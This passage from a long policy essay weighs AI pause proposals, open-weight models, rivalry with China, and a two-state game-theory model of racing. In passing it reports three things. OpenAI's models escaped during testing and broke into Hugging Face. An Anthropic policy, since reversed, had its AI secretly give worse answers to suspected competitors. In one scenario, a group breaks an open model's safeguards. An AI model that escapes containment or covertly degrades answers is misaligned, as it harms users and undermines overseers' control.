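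Another commenter doubted that countries would agree to pause. If ten countries each had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all ten would agree would be about one in ten million. Someone else replied that the decisions wouldn't be independent, because every government would see the same evidence about the dangers of AI. That is a fair correction, although governments can interpret the same evidence very differently.

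Barnett accepts that his argument may show only that an indefinite pause is impractical. He thinks that would still be a reason not to campaign for one. But a pause that collapses early would have very different consequences for power from one that lasts. After an early collapse, the companies would start racing again and governments may keep some extra inspectors. The outcome that worries him requires enforcement to succeed for decades.

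### Enforcement without a world government

Barnett's main evidence that countries can't enforce a worldwide pause voluntarily is the survival of tax havens. Governments would all collect more tax if none undercut the others, but each can gain by undercutting. The reward for breaking an AI pause could be far greater. Barnett suggests that the first country to defect might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

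But superintelligence, unlike a tax haven, is frightening, and several commenters expected countries to hold back from it for their own safety, much as they do with biological weapons. One noted that dictators especially wouldn't want to lose power to a machine. Barnett answered that governments keep burning fossil fuels despite knowing the risks, and that Vladimir Putin was taking great personal risks to expand Russia. A single government that thought the danger was exaggerated would be enough to break the consensus.

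Nuclear controls are the most obvious case of enforcement without a world government. Scher and colleagues model much of their agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and relies on inspectors who monitor more than 700 facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which left it. Still, there are probably fewer nuclear states than there would have been without the treaty.

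Whether that record is good enough depends on the purpose of the pause. If the goal is to delay superintelligence for some years so that institutions can prepare, a system as imperfect as the nuclear one could be well worth having. MIRI wants more than that because it thinks one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. It would therefore have powerful states attack those that don't comply, as Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. For a small country, two superpowers that each have a veto and a right to bomb violators might differ little from a world government.

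Cheaper training would weaken the nuclear comparison. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which only large, unusual facilities can produce. Frontier AI has a similar bottleneck today because nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories. If a decade of research cut the cost of a dangerous training run to a few thousand dollars, inspectors would have no equivalent of an enrichment plant to look for.

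### Watching data centres or watching people

Some defenders of a pause think Barnett exaggerates how much surveillance it would need. He quotes a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officers watch for forbidden activity. One commenter said that if AI had hardly advanced by 2230, the most likely explanation would be strong norms against building it, together with controls on specialised hardware. Another argued that governments would only need to ban huge concentrations of chips at first.

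This reply is convincing at the start of a pause. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s because of their size and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government could therefore stop the largest training runs without learning anything about what most people do with their computers.

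The defender who wanted to ban only large concentrations of compute conceded that the limits would have to fall as algorithms improved, and hoped that by then people would accept a "reduced personal compute allowance". The commenter thereby granted much of Barnett's case, because controls can stay limited to data centres only if research slows enough to keep small computers harmless.

A taboo might help enforce a pause with less policing. Human cloning is the usual example, since scientists seem to have left it alone without anyone watching every laboratory. Barnett doubts that AI would inspire the same restraint, because rich companies are already trying to build it, few people find it disgusting, and gamers use the same kind of chips. One success could also be enough to undermine a pause, because people can copy software cheaply, whereas each human clone would cost millions of dollars.

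Inspectors may also have to look at more than training. Under MIRI's draft, they would mainly check whether chips are training a model or running one, which would reveal much less about users than the optical taps in Plan A. Scher and colleagues could propose this because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. They warned that a later agreement might need to monitor what people used AI for. Since AI now does much more of the research at companies like Anthropic, an agreement today would probably have to stop people from using existing models to improve algorithms, and inspectors could hardly enforce that without seeing some of the work.

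### Brief pauses need less machinery

Many of Barnett's critics weren't defending an indefinite pause. One said that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause would come from shorter pauses, and Barnett replied that they mostly agreed. Another wanted a "stop button" that governments could use if AI became too dangerous, while allowing safe systems to continue. Barnett said he had no objection to good permanent rules against dangerous AI, if anyone knew how to write them. He also supported compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for releasing powerful systems.

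He agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and he would accept a police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous AI is. Two people could agree about what enforcement would involve and still disagree about whether the danger justifies it.

A pause of a year or two would not require most of MIRI's agreement. In the table's example, a $1 billion training run would still cost $64 million after two years of unrestricted research, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and leave researchers alone. Governments would still need access to those data centres and some way to punish companies that cheated.

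The powers could also outlast the emergency, as Barnett's German example suggests. Legislatures could reduce that risk by having the pause and the powers expire on the same date unless they voted to renew both. Voters might be frightened enough to support renewal every time, but the government would have to seek their support each time. In MIRI's agreement, however, the restrictions continue until the United States and China both agree to end them.

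## The open-source case for spreading AI without slowing it

People who distrust both the leading companies and the governments that would enforce a pause sometimes prefer to give advanced AI to as many people as possible, usually by publishing model weights. They expect those who have it to check one another, as rival firms and political parties do, without anyone having to stop development or decide who may take part.

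Whether open-sourcing AI would keep power from concentrating depends on how much a model helps someone whose opponent has the same model and far more hardware.

### Different reasons for openness

The best-known supporters of open AI disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they want openness for different reasons.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, based his argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) mainly on free markets. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all to build as fast as they could, and he opposed any government-protected cartel. He called it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill everyone, and thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI.

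Yann LeCun cares more about culture and information. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that open development was better than development "behind closed doors by a handful of companies", though he added that not every model can or should be open. In a post that year, reproduced in *Regulate Us!*, he warned that campaigns about AI's dangers would leave a few companies in control.

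LeCun, who has since left Meta, developed the argument in a 2026 speech at the United Nations (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He expects AI assistants to supply almost all the information people see. He argues that every assistant has biases, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a choice of newspapers. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, so he helped start Project Tapestry, whose members train a shared model on their own computers with their own data and exchange only the model's numerical parameters. Each member can then adapt the model.

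He thinks people greatly overstate the dangers of open models, and he compares limits on access to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He also says AI systems can improve themselves only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so this limit is less reassuring than it sounds.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, focuses on what happens if AI does become extremely powerful in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that a computer is. Rules that require safe models would therefore leave the public with a restricted service instead of the models themselves. People inside the companies would still have the full model, which they could modify,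 study and use to build the next one. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal a copy, train their own or get a job where they could use one. Howard fears that the groups that succeeded could become more powerful than any state.

Howard would regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development, and would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face complicates that view. OpenAI was technically using its models when they escaped, but it was only testing them, and rules about medical or industrial uses would not have applied.

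If AI turns out to be very dangerous, LeCun's argument gets weaker. Howard's gets stronger in one respect, because the gap between insiders and the public would matter more, but a criminal with the full model could also do more harm.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began with an argument from thermodynamics. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a physicist writing as beff, argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and that life is one result. Followers see technological growth as a continuation of this process and want to speed it up. This argument gives no particular reason to care how many people control the technology, but the movement has since taken up that subject. Verdon debated concentrated power and open source on a16z's podcast *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* in April 2026.

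### The open-weights letter

The case for openness gained much broader corporate support on 24 July 2026 with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Willison says 235 companies had signed by early August. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, recruited signatories and devoted his first post on X to the letter, writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as quoted by The State of AI. Meta, Amazon, Google and Andreessen's firm signed. OpenAI also signed after a short delay, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI shared Anthropic's wariness.

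The signatories say that open weights would let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. Customers could keep control of their data and would not depend on one supplier. Competition would spread from models to chips, cloud services and applications. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since a breach or hidden flaw in one model could affect everyone who uses it.

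Open-source advocates admit that open weights carry real risks and that modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss.

Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres, and anyone who downloads a large model needs one or the other. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why the signatories focus on competition between models and say little about who owns the computers. Their only request on that subject is that policymakers expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers.

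The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but the letter contains no objection to a pause. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within days of the letter. A government could limit the size of training runs and still let developers publish models trained below the limit. But publishing would get harder to allow in a very long pause, because people could keep improving the published models on unmonitored computers.

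### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg does object to slowing down. On 10 August he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay that expands his July article. He thinks the usual plan for safety, in which researchers take enough time to make one superintelligence benevolent, can't succeed because people want incompatible things, and a single system would have to favour some people's values over others'. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power between many people, each with AI agents that serve that person's goals.

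His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their own systems.

The lawyer example works well because courts limit how much extra resources help. Judges hear both sides and can restrict the length of their arguments, so a thousand lawyers aren't a thousand times better than one. Markets, elections and wars have fewer such limits.

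Zuckerberg's own plans would also distribute AI unequally. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra compute to those who wanted more. Everyone might then have the same agent, but a rich company could run far more copies than a poor household. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes the related objection that "access is not power", because people don't control an agent provided by one of the world's largest platforms.

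Publishing weights would answer that objection better than a free service would, but Meta plans to publish only some of its models. On the day of the essay, according to Fortune (2026), it announced an open model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer. It promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would have to be careful about what it published because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025).

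He accepts some inequality. He would have the leading companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so officials could repair critical systems before the public got access. He opposes delaying releases for that purpose because he says even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk. But he concedes that taking more time might be safer if American companies were more than a few months ahead. He also says companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour.

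Meta will let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, because Zuckerberg thinks nobody, including himself, should decide alone. But he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who disagreed with him.

Zuckerberg's most important concession in the essay is that an AI system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity. If a company with 5 per cent of the world's compute alone made that improvement, its hardware would be worth 500 units, compared with 95 for everyone else combined, or more than five times as much. Even a company with 1 per cent would have slightly more effective compute than everyone else combined.

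If others got the same improvement, the ratio would return to 5 to 95. Zuckerberg hopes several companies will reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of their capacity to ordinary people's goals. The public's share of power under that plan depends on a few owners of giant data centres continuing to give it away.

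### The same model with a thousand times the compute

No company can take a model away from people who have its weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says this could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He also says people today can use an open model but can't improve on it, which is a little too strong, since people often train open models further for particular jobs. But few could train a successor that rivals the best models.

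Suppose a small firm and a giant company download the same model. The small firm has enough hardware to run 100 copies, and the giant company has enough to run 100,000. The table uses invented numbers to show what each could do.

| Task | Small firm | Giant company |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that takes one copy a minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Check a million programs for security flaws, at one hour each | 14 months | 10 hours |
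| Solve a problem that one attempt in 100,000 solves, with one attempt per copy | 0.1 per cent chance | 63 per cent chance |
| Train a successor that would take the company three months | 250 years | 3 months |

The firm can answer a single question as well as the company can. Much of what people want from AI is of this kind, including medical advice, translation and perhaps the lawyer in Zuckerberg's example. The company has an advantage when a task can be divided between many copies of the model or repeated until an attempt succeeds.

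The advantage may be much less than a thousandfold. Copies may duplicate one another's work, and experiments may take the same time however many copies there are. If output rose only with the square root of compute, the company would get about 32 times as much done as the firm.

Many small holders can also match a large one when each has a small part of the job. If a thousand firms each checked their own thousand programs, they would finish in ten hours, as fast as the company could check all million. This supports the claim that wide access helps people defend their computers. Defenders would still have to install the repairs, though, and an attacker might need only one program that somebody had missed.

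Training a frontier model is harder to share out this way. Together, the thousand firms have as much compute as the company, but they would have to connect it, agree on what to train and pass huge amounts of data between sites. Howard suggested that gamers could pool their graphics cards, and Project Tapestry is an attempt at pooling between institutions. If such projects reach the frontier, open development will spread power much more than it does now.

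The company can also withhold the successor it trains. After three months, the company might have a far better model while the thousand firms still have the old one. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, so the firms could wait for another developer to publish something comparable, but this would give them little protection if progress became very fast.

Publishing weights does a lot to protect customers from a company that wants to overcharge them or cut them off, but much less to protect people from a small group with a better model that no outsider has seen. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, but publishing last year's model doesn't prevent that.

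A lack of hardware is a bigger barrier than a lack of software, because volunteers can replace missing software more easily than a missing data centre. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a developer publishes a model but withholds the software that makes it a reliable agent, and volunteers quickly write their own.

### A public competitor

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the cost of compute more seriously than most supporters of open AI. Training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars in total, and the universities whose research made these models possible have little access to them. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons, a shared institution with its own frontier-scale compute, advanced models and leading researchers. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute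 to it.

One of Konwinski's examples is an Anthropic policy that could make its AI secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Scientists who could do frontier work only inside such companies would depend on decisions like this.

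Konwinski also compares AI with the early internet, which telephone and computer companies could have closed. Vint Cerf helped develop open rules for connecting networks, and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web on which anyone could build. The comparison is a useful reminder that openness was a choice. But anyone could adopt those rules cheaply, whereas a published recipe for a frontier model would do little for a university without a data centre. This is presumably why Konwinski asks for money as well as openness.

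The commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. Konwinski hopes that a smaller budget would push its researchers towards methods that the companies overlook. The commons might also act as a check on the companies without equalling them, since independent experts with good models could expose a dangerous claim or find a hidden flaw. Somebody would still have to decide which researchers got the compute, though at a public institution that person could answer to more than shareholders.

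Konwinski's essay does not rule out a pause. A limit on the largest training runs might even help the commons, because it could afford to match a $1 billion run long before it could match a $10 billion one.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with the accelerationists that centralised control is dangerous but doesn't think faster technology is always better. He thinks both accelerationists and their opponents are too willing to rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted by Unchained). *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) defines his alternative, d/acc, as decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. People would prioritise speeding up technologies that help them protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, over those that help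 someone attack or dominate.

Defensive work partly answers the worry that attackers gain more than defenders from open AI. If buildings already filtered the air well, a criminal with a good model could do less harm, and governments would have less reason to restrict the model. But it takes time, and Buterin thinks superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years.

He therefore says accelerating the good isn't enough, and supports making people legally liable for harm from AI. If liability proved too weak, he would consider a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not stop one company and spare another.

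The rule would cover only industrial-scale hardware, so ordinary computers would keep working. In the earlier example, the giant company would lose most or all of its 100,000 copies, while people with open models at home would keep theirs. Buterin's pause would therefore reduce the compute advantage that large companies keep even when weights are published. It would also give three institutions the power to shut down most of the world's AI, though they couldn't use that power to favour anyone. All three would have to agree to keep the chips running.

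### Testing and the charge of gatekeeping

Anthropic didn't sign the open-weights letter. Three days after the letter's date, Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called open-weight ones without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists and hostile governments would ignore the ban.

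He proposed that the United States stop China from getting advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and that it act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. He also proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

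Distillation affects who holds power because it lets a developer with fewer chips catch up cheaply. Amodei objects that it brings China's best models within a few months of America's. Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories defend it as a normal way of learning from existing technology. The signatories accept targeted action against unlawful copying, so the dispute is mainly about how much copying to allow. Strict limits would slow small American developers as well as Chinese ones unless the rules distinguished between them.

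The testing rule would apply equally to open and closed models, but open models might find it harder to pass. If a closed model could help with hacking, its developer could still release it while blocking some requests and watching for suspicious accounts. The developer of an equally capable open model couldn't rely on those measures, because users could remove them. Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If those models couldn't pass the test, the rule would in effect ban publishing the best open models, though Amodei doesn't ask for a ban. He says testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and he points to research that may make them safer.

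Critics replied that concentrated control over access was itself the main danger. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected several of these responses, though it found that many people who disagreed with Amodei called the statement reasonable. It objected that every such plan depends on somebody deciding who gets access to intelligence, and that nobody explains why those people would be safer or wiser than anyone else. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the concerns about hacking credible but thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open models would leave other countries to lead in them.

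The complaint about gatekeepers is fair, but it applies to open-source AI too. A company that trains a frontier model decides whether to publish it, and Meta has changed its mind more than once. A public testing body would at least have to apply stated criteria. It would concentrate power less if it tested for a few specific dangers and developers could appeal its decisions.

Amodei and the letter's signatories also disagree about whether access helps defenders more than attackers. The critics' best example is the Hugging Face incident, in which an open Chinese model helped the company defend itself against OpenAI's. But that success against hackers is weak evidence about biology, Amodei's main worry, where an attacker might make a pandemic virus quickly while a vaccine took years to develop and distribute.

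Misuse of open models could also concentrate power. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, a research collective breaks an open model's safeguards. The unrestricted versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack small businesses, which then have to buy protection from closed AI companies. Governments ban publication of the largest models. Alexander also expects a ban after the first serious incident, so he sees little point in campaigning for one now. Supporters of open weights who share his prediction have a reason to help design the tests now, since a government writing rules in a panic would probably allow much less.

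## The argument for staying ahead of authoritarian rivals

Some people think rivalry with China should settle whether to pause AI. They expect someone to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and want a democracy to get it before an authoritarian state does. If the United States paused alone, they argue, one country would still end up dominating the others, but its citizens wouldn't be able to vote out their leaders.

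Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of this argument in 2024, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and 292 coalition troops died, compared with at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI progress became fast enough. He thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were used, because better sensors and tiny drones would find the rival's submarines and missile launchers.

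Aschenbrenner also fears that a dictator with robot police could rule indefinitely. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he doesn't claim that Americans have them. He wants people to remain free to disagree and correct their mistakes.

The Gulf War comparison leaves out the decades the coalition had spent building its weapons and training people to use them. A country that leads in AI models still has to manufacture things, and China is very good at that. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why model capabilities should be decisive while manufacturing, energy and alliances "fade into the background". But Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

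### A lead to spend

Many people who want America to stay ahead also want it to be careful, and they hope a big enough lead would allow both. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had only a two-month lead.

He thinks a treaty between closely matched rivals would be very unstable. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built some more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, a country could win that lead by cheating. He therefore proposes that the United States get so far ahead that China knows it has lost, and then offer a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not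 to interfere in its affairs.

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. He wanted to deny China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, estimated that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argued that talks with China would go best from a position of great strength. (Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.)

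In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression.

A lead over authoritarian rivals makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Several American companies are racing one another, and each could use up that time trying to beat the rest. In January, Amodei proposed addressing this with a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic wanted.

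By September, Amodei (2026) wanted AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for the change: AI was doing much more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking a global agreement. He still didn't want America to give up its lead.

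On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would introduce controls, some of which would constrain China, while Chinese leaders limited their own AI because it threatened the Communist Party. This would slow AI development globally without a treaty. But each country would have to trust the other's reasons for holding back, and Chinese leaders who feared falling behind might decide that the Americans were a bigger threat than AI.

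### One laboratory stopping alone

Anthropic's objection to a unilateral pause in June 2026 was much narrower. It concerned a pause by a single laboratory, after which the new front-runner could easily have been OpenAI or Google. Someone who considered the American and Chinese governments equally dangerous could accept the objection.

Anthropic also conceded that one laboratory could stop immediately, but argued that stopping alone "accomplishes much less" because it wouldn't start the wider public deliberation Anthropic wanted. That seems right if the laboratory pauses quietly, but a market leader that explained why it had stopped might start a lot of deliberation.

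Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. It committed to admitting outside evaluators, and in late November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, a delay that would barely slow it down. But Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had weakened an earlier, much stronger promise to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company attributed that decision to a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of caution.

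That explanation shows how easily people can confuse the two arguments. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. That fear would be reasonable if a whole country stopped. But if only one company stopped, its American competitors would still be there, so China's progress is a poor excuse for a single company to keep going.

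### Power in a democracy's hands

A victory by a democracy would still concentrate power. The robot police in Aschenbrenner's essay would obey an elected president as reliably as they would a dictator, and Aschenbrenner can only hope that American constitutional traditions would restrain whoever commanded them. Amodei, who is more worried, ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those who might abuse it, and compares them to an immune system that could turn on the body it protects.

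Amodei has proposed safeguards. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and subject them to oversight by courts and legislatures. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government the right to AI as capable as the government's. These rules would help, but they would have to be in force before the advantage arrived, and the officials they were meant to restrain would have to agree to them.

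Foreigners would have less protection, since they can't vote in American elections. A country with overwhelming power may treat others according to its needs, whatever its constitution. Some critics add that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own citizens, and that other countries should worry more about whether that government is aggressive. Defenders of an American lead reply that the United States has spent most of the past 80 years supporting an international order in which countries mostly don't invade one another. That record is some evidence for their view, but it comes from a period when rivals could still resist the United States.

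Even so, the comparison could favour a democracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a democracy with a decisive strategic advantage would have a 30 per cent chance of using it to entrench its rulers, and an autocracy 90 per cent. If the United States raced and had an 80 per cent chance of beating an autocracy to that advantage, the overall chance of entrenched rule would be 42 per cent. If it paused alone and its chance of winning fell to 40 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 66 per cent. But if both countries paused, and this halved each one's original chance of gaining the advantage, the overall chance would fall to 21 per cent. Someone who trusts democracies much more than autocracies can therefore oppose a unilateral pause and still want a joint one.

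The 30 per cent might also rise during the race. Like Kokotajlo, Amodei worries that people will lose influence over governments once the economy no longer needs their work, and he fears this is already starting. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, and by January 2026 the richest person in the world had passed that share. Some legal protections also depend on surveillance taking a lot of work. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. People would not have had time to listen to all the recordings, but AI could do it.

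Racing could make these problems worse, because a government determined to win would have reason to automate its economy and army as fast as possible. A democracy might be much less democratic by the time it won. This doesn't make a unilateral pause attractive, since people in an autocracy have even less protection. But the less the two possible winners differ, the less risk of catastrophe it makes sense to accept in order to influence which one wins.

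### Talking about a race

Describing AI development as a race can also make a race more likely. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) told a congressional committee that America must win, and that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism". By May 2026, Anthropic was warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but in the same document it urged America to build a commanding lead, so the new wording may not have reassured Chinese officials.

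Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China, and China's commerce ministry attacked it within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In a letter published by The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that the study didn't cover political leaders.

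Politer language would have a limited effect, because Beijing would presumably object to losing the chips however Amodei worded the proposal. The bigger difficulty is what America would do after winning. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but Amodei wants democracies to limit repression inside autocracies, and he raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who reads both has good reason to think that losing would mean the end of the regime.

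The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* instead recommends a United Nations process that would give a body no single coalition controls the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. That might reassure China more than Amodei's coalition would, but the United States would have to accept limits set partly by its rivals.

### A model of two rival states

Critics of a moratorium often say that racing is in each country's interest whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that this is true only under some conditions. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

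Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to get superintelligence first, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes this risk. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of experts.

A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and when W is 0, losing is as good as winning. If either state loses control of its AI, both get −C. C can be greater than 1, because losing control may be much worse than winning is good.

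If *p* is a state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is:

*p* × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − *p*) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

Here s is the state's own safety level and t is its rival's. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ, which is high when nobody is sure what building superintelligence would take. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, it gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability.

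With two equal rivals, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each state has a 50 per cent chance if both do the same thing and an 82 per cent chance if it races alone. If C is 4, the payoff from racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. The table gives the payoffs for three illustrative values of C.

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
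| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. When C is 4, each state does best by doing what the other does, so the result depends on trust. When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races. For equal rivals, the boundaries between these three cases are at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

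A large part of that range supports Amodei's refusal to pause alone. If a state pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent, because its rival is still racing.

A smaller prize (W) makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater doubt about the technology (σ) also makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing alone wins only 68 per cent of the time, and the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

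People who most fear authoritarian rivals are in effect claiming that W is close to 1 and C is fairly low. If life under a permanent foreign dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction, a government might accept a substantial risk of extinction to avoid it. Describing AI development as a race also encourages governments to accept that risk, because it convinces each side that the loser gets nothing.

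Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see C as high. They cite polls in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in Britain. This is thin evidence about what the American and Chinese governments would give up, since signing a declaration requires almost no sacrifice. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

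The model also leaves out a lot, since it has only two states, they choose only once, and the same 0.15 determines both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it is. Even if both states pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence, though safely, and if W is 1 the other gets nothing. So even a moratorium that both states wanted to keep could leave power as concentrated as a race would.

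### Who wants a deal and who would keep it

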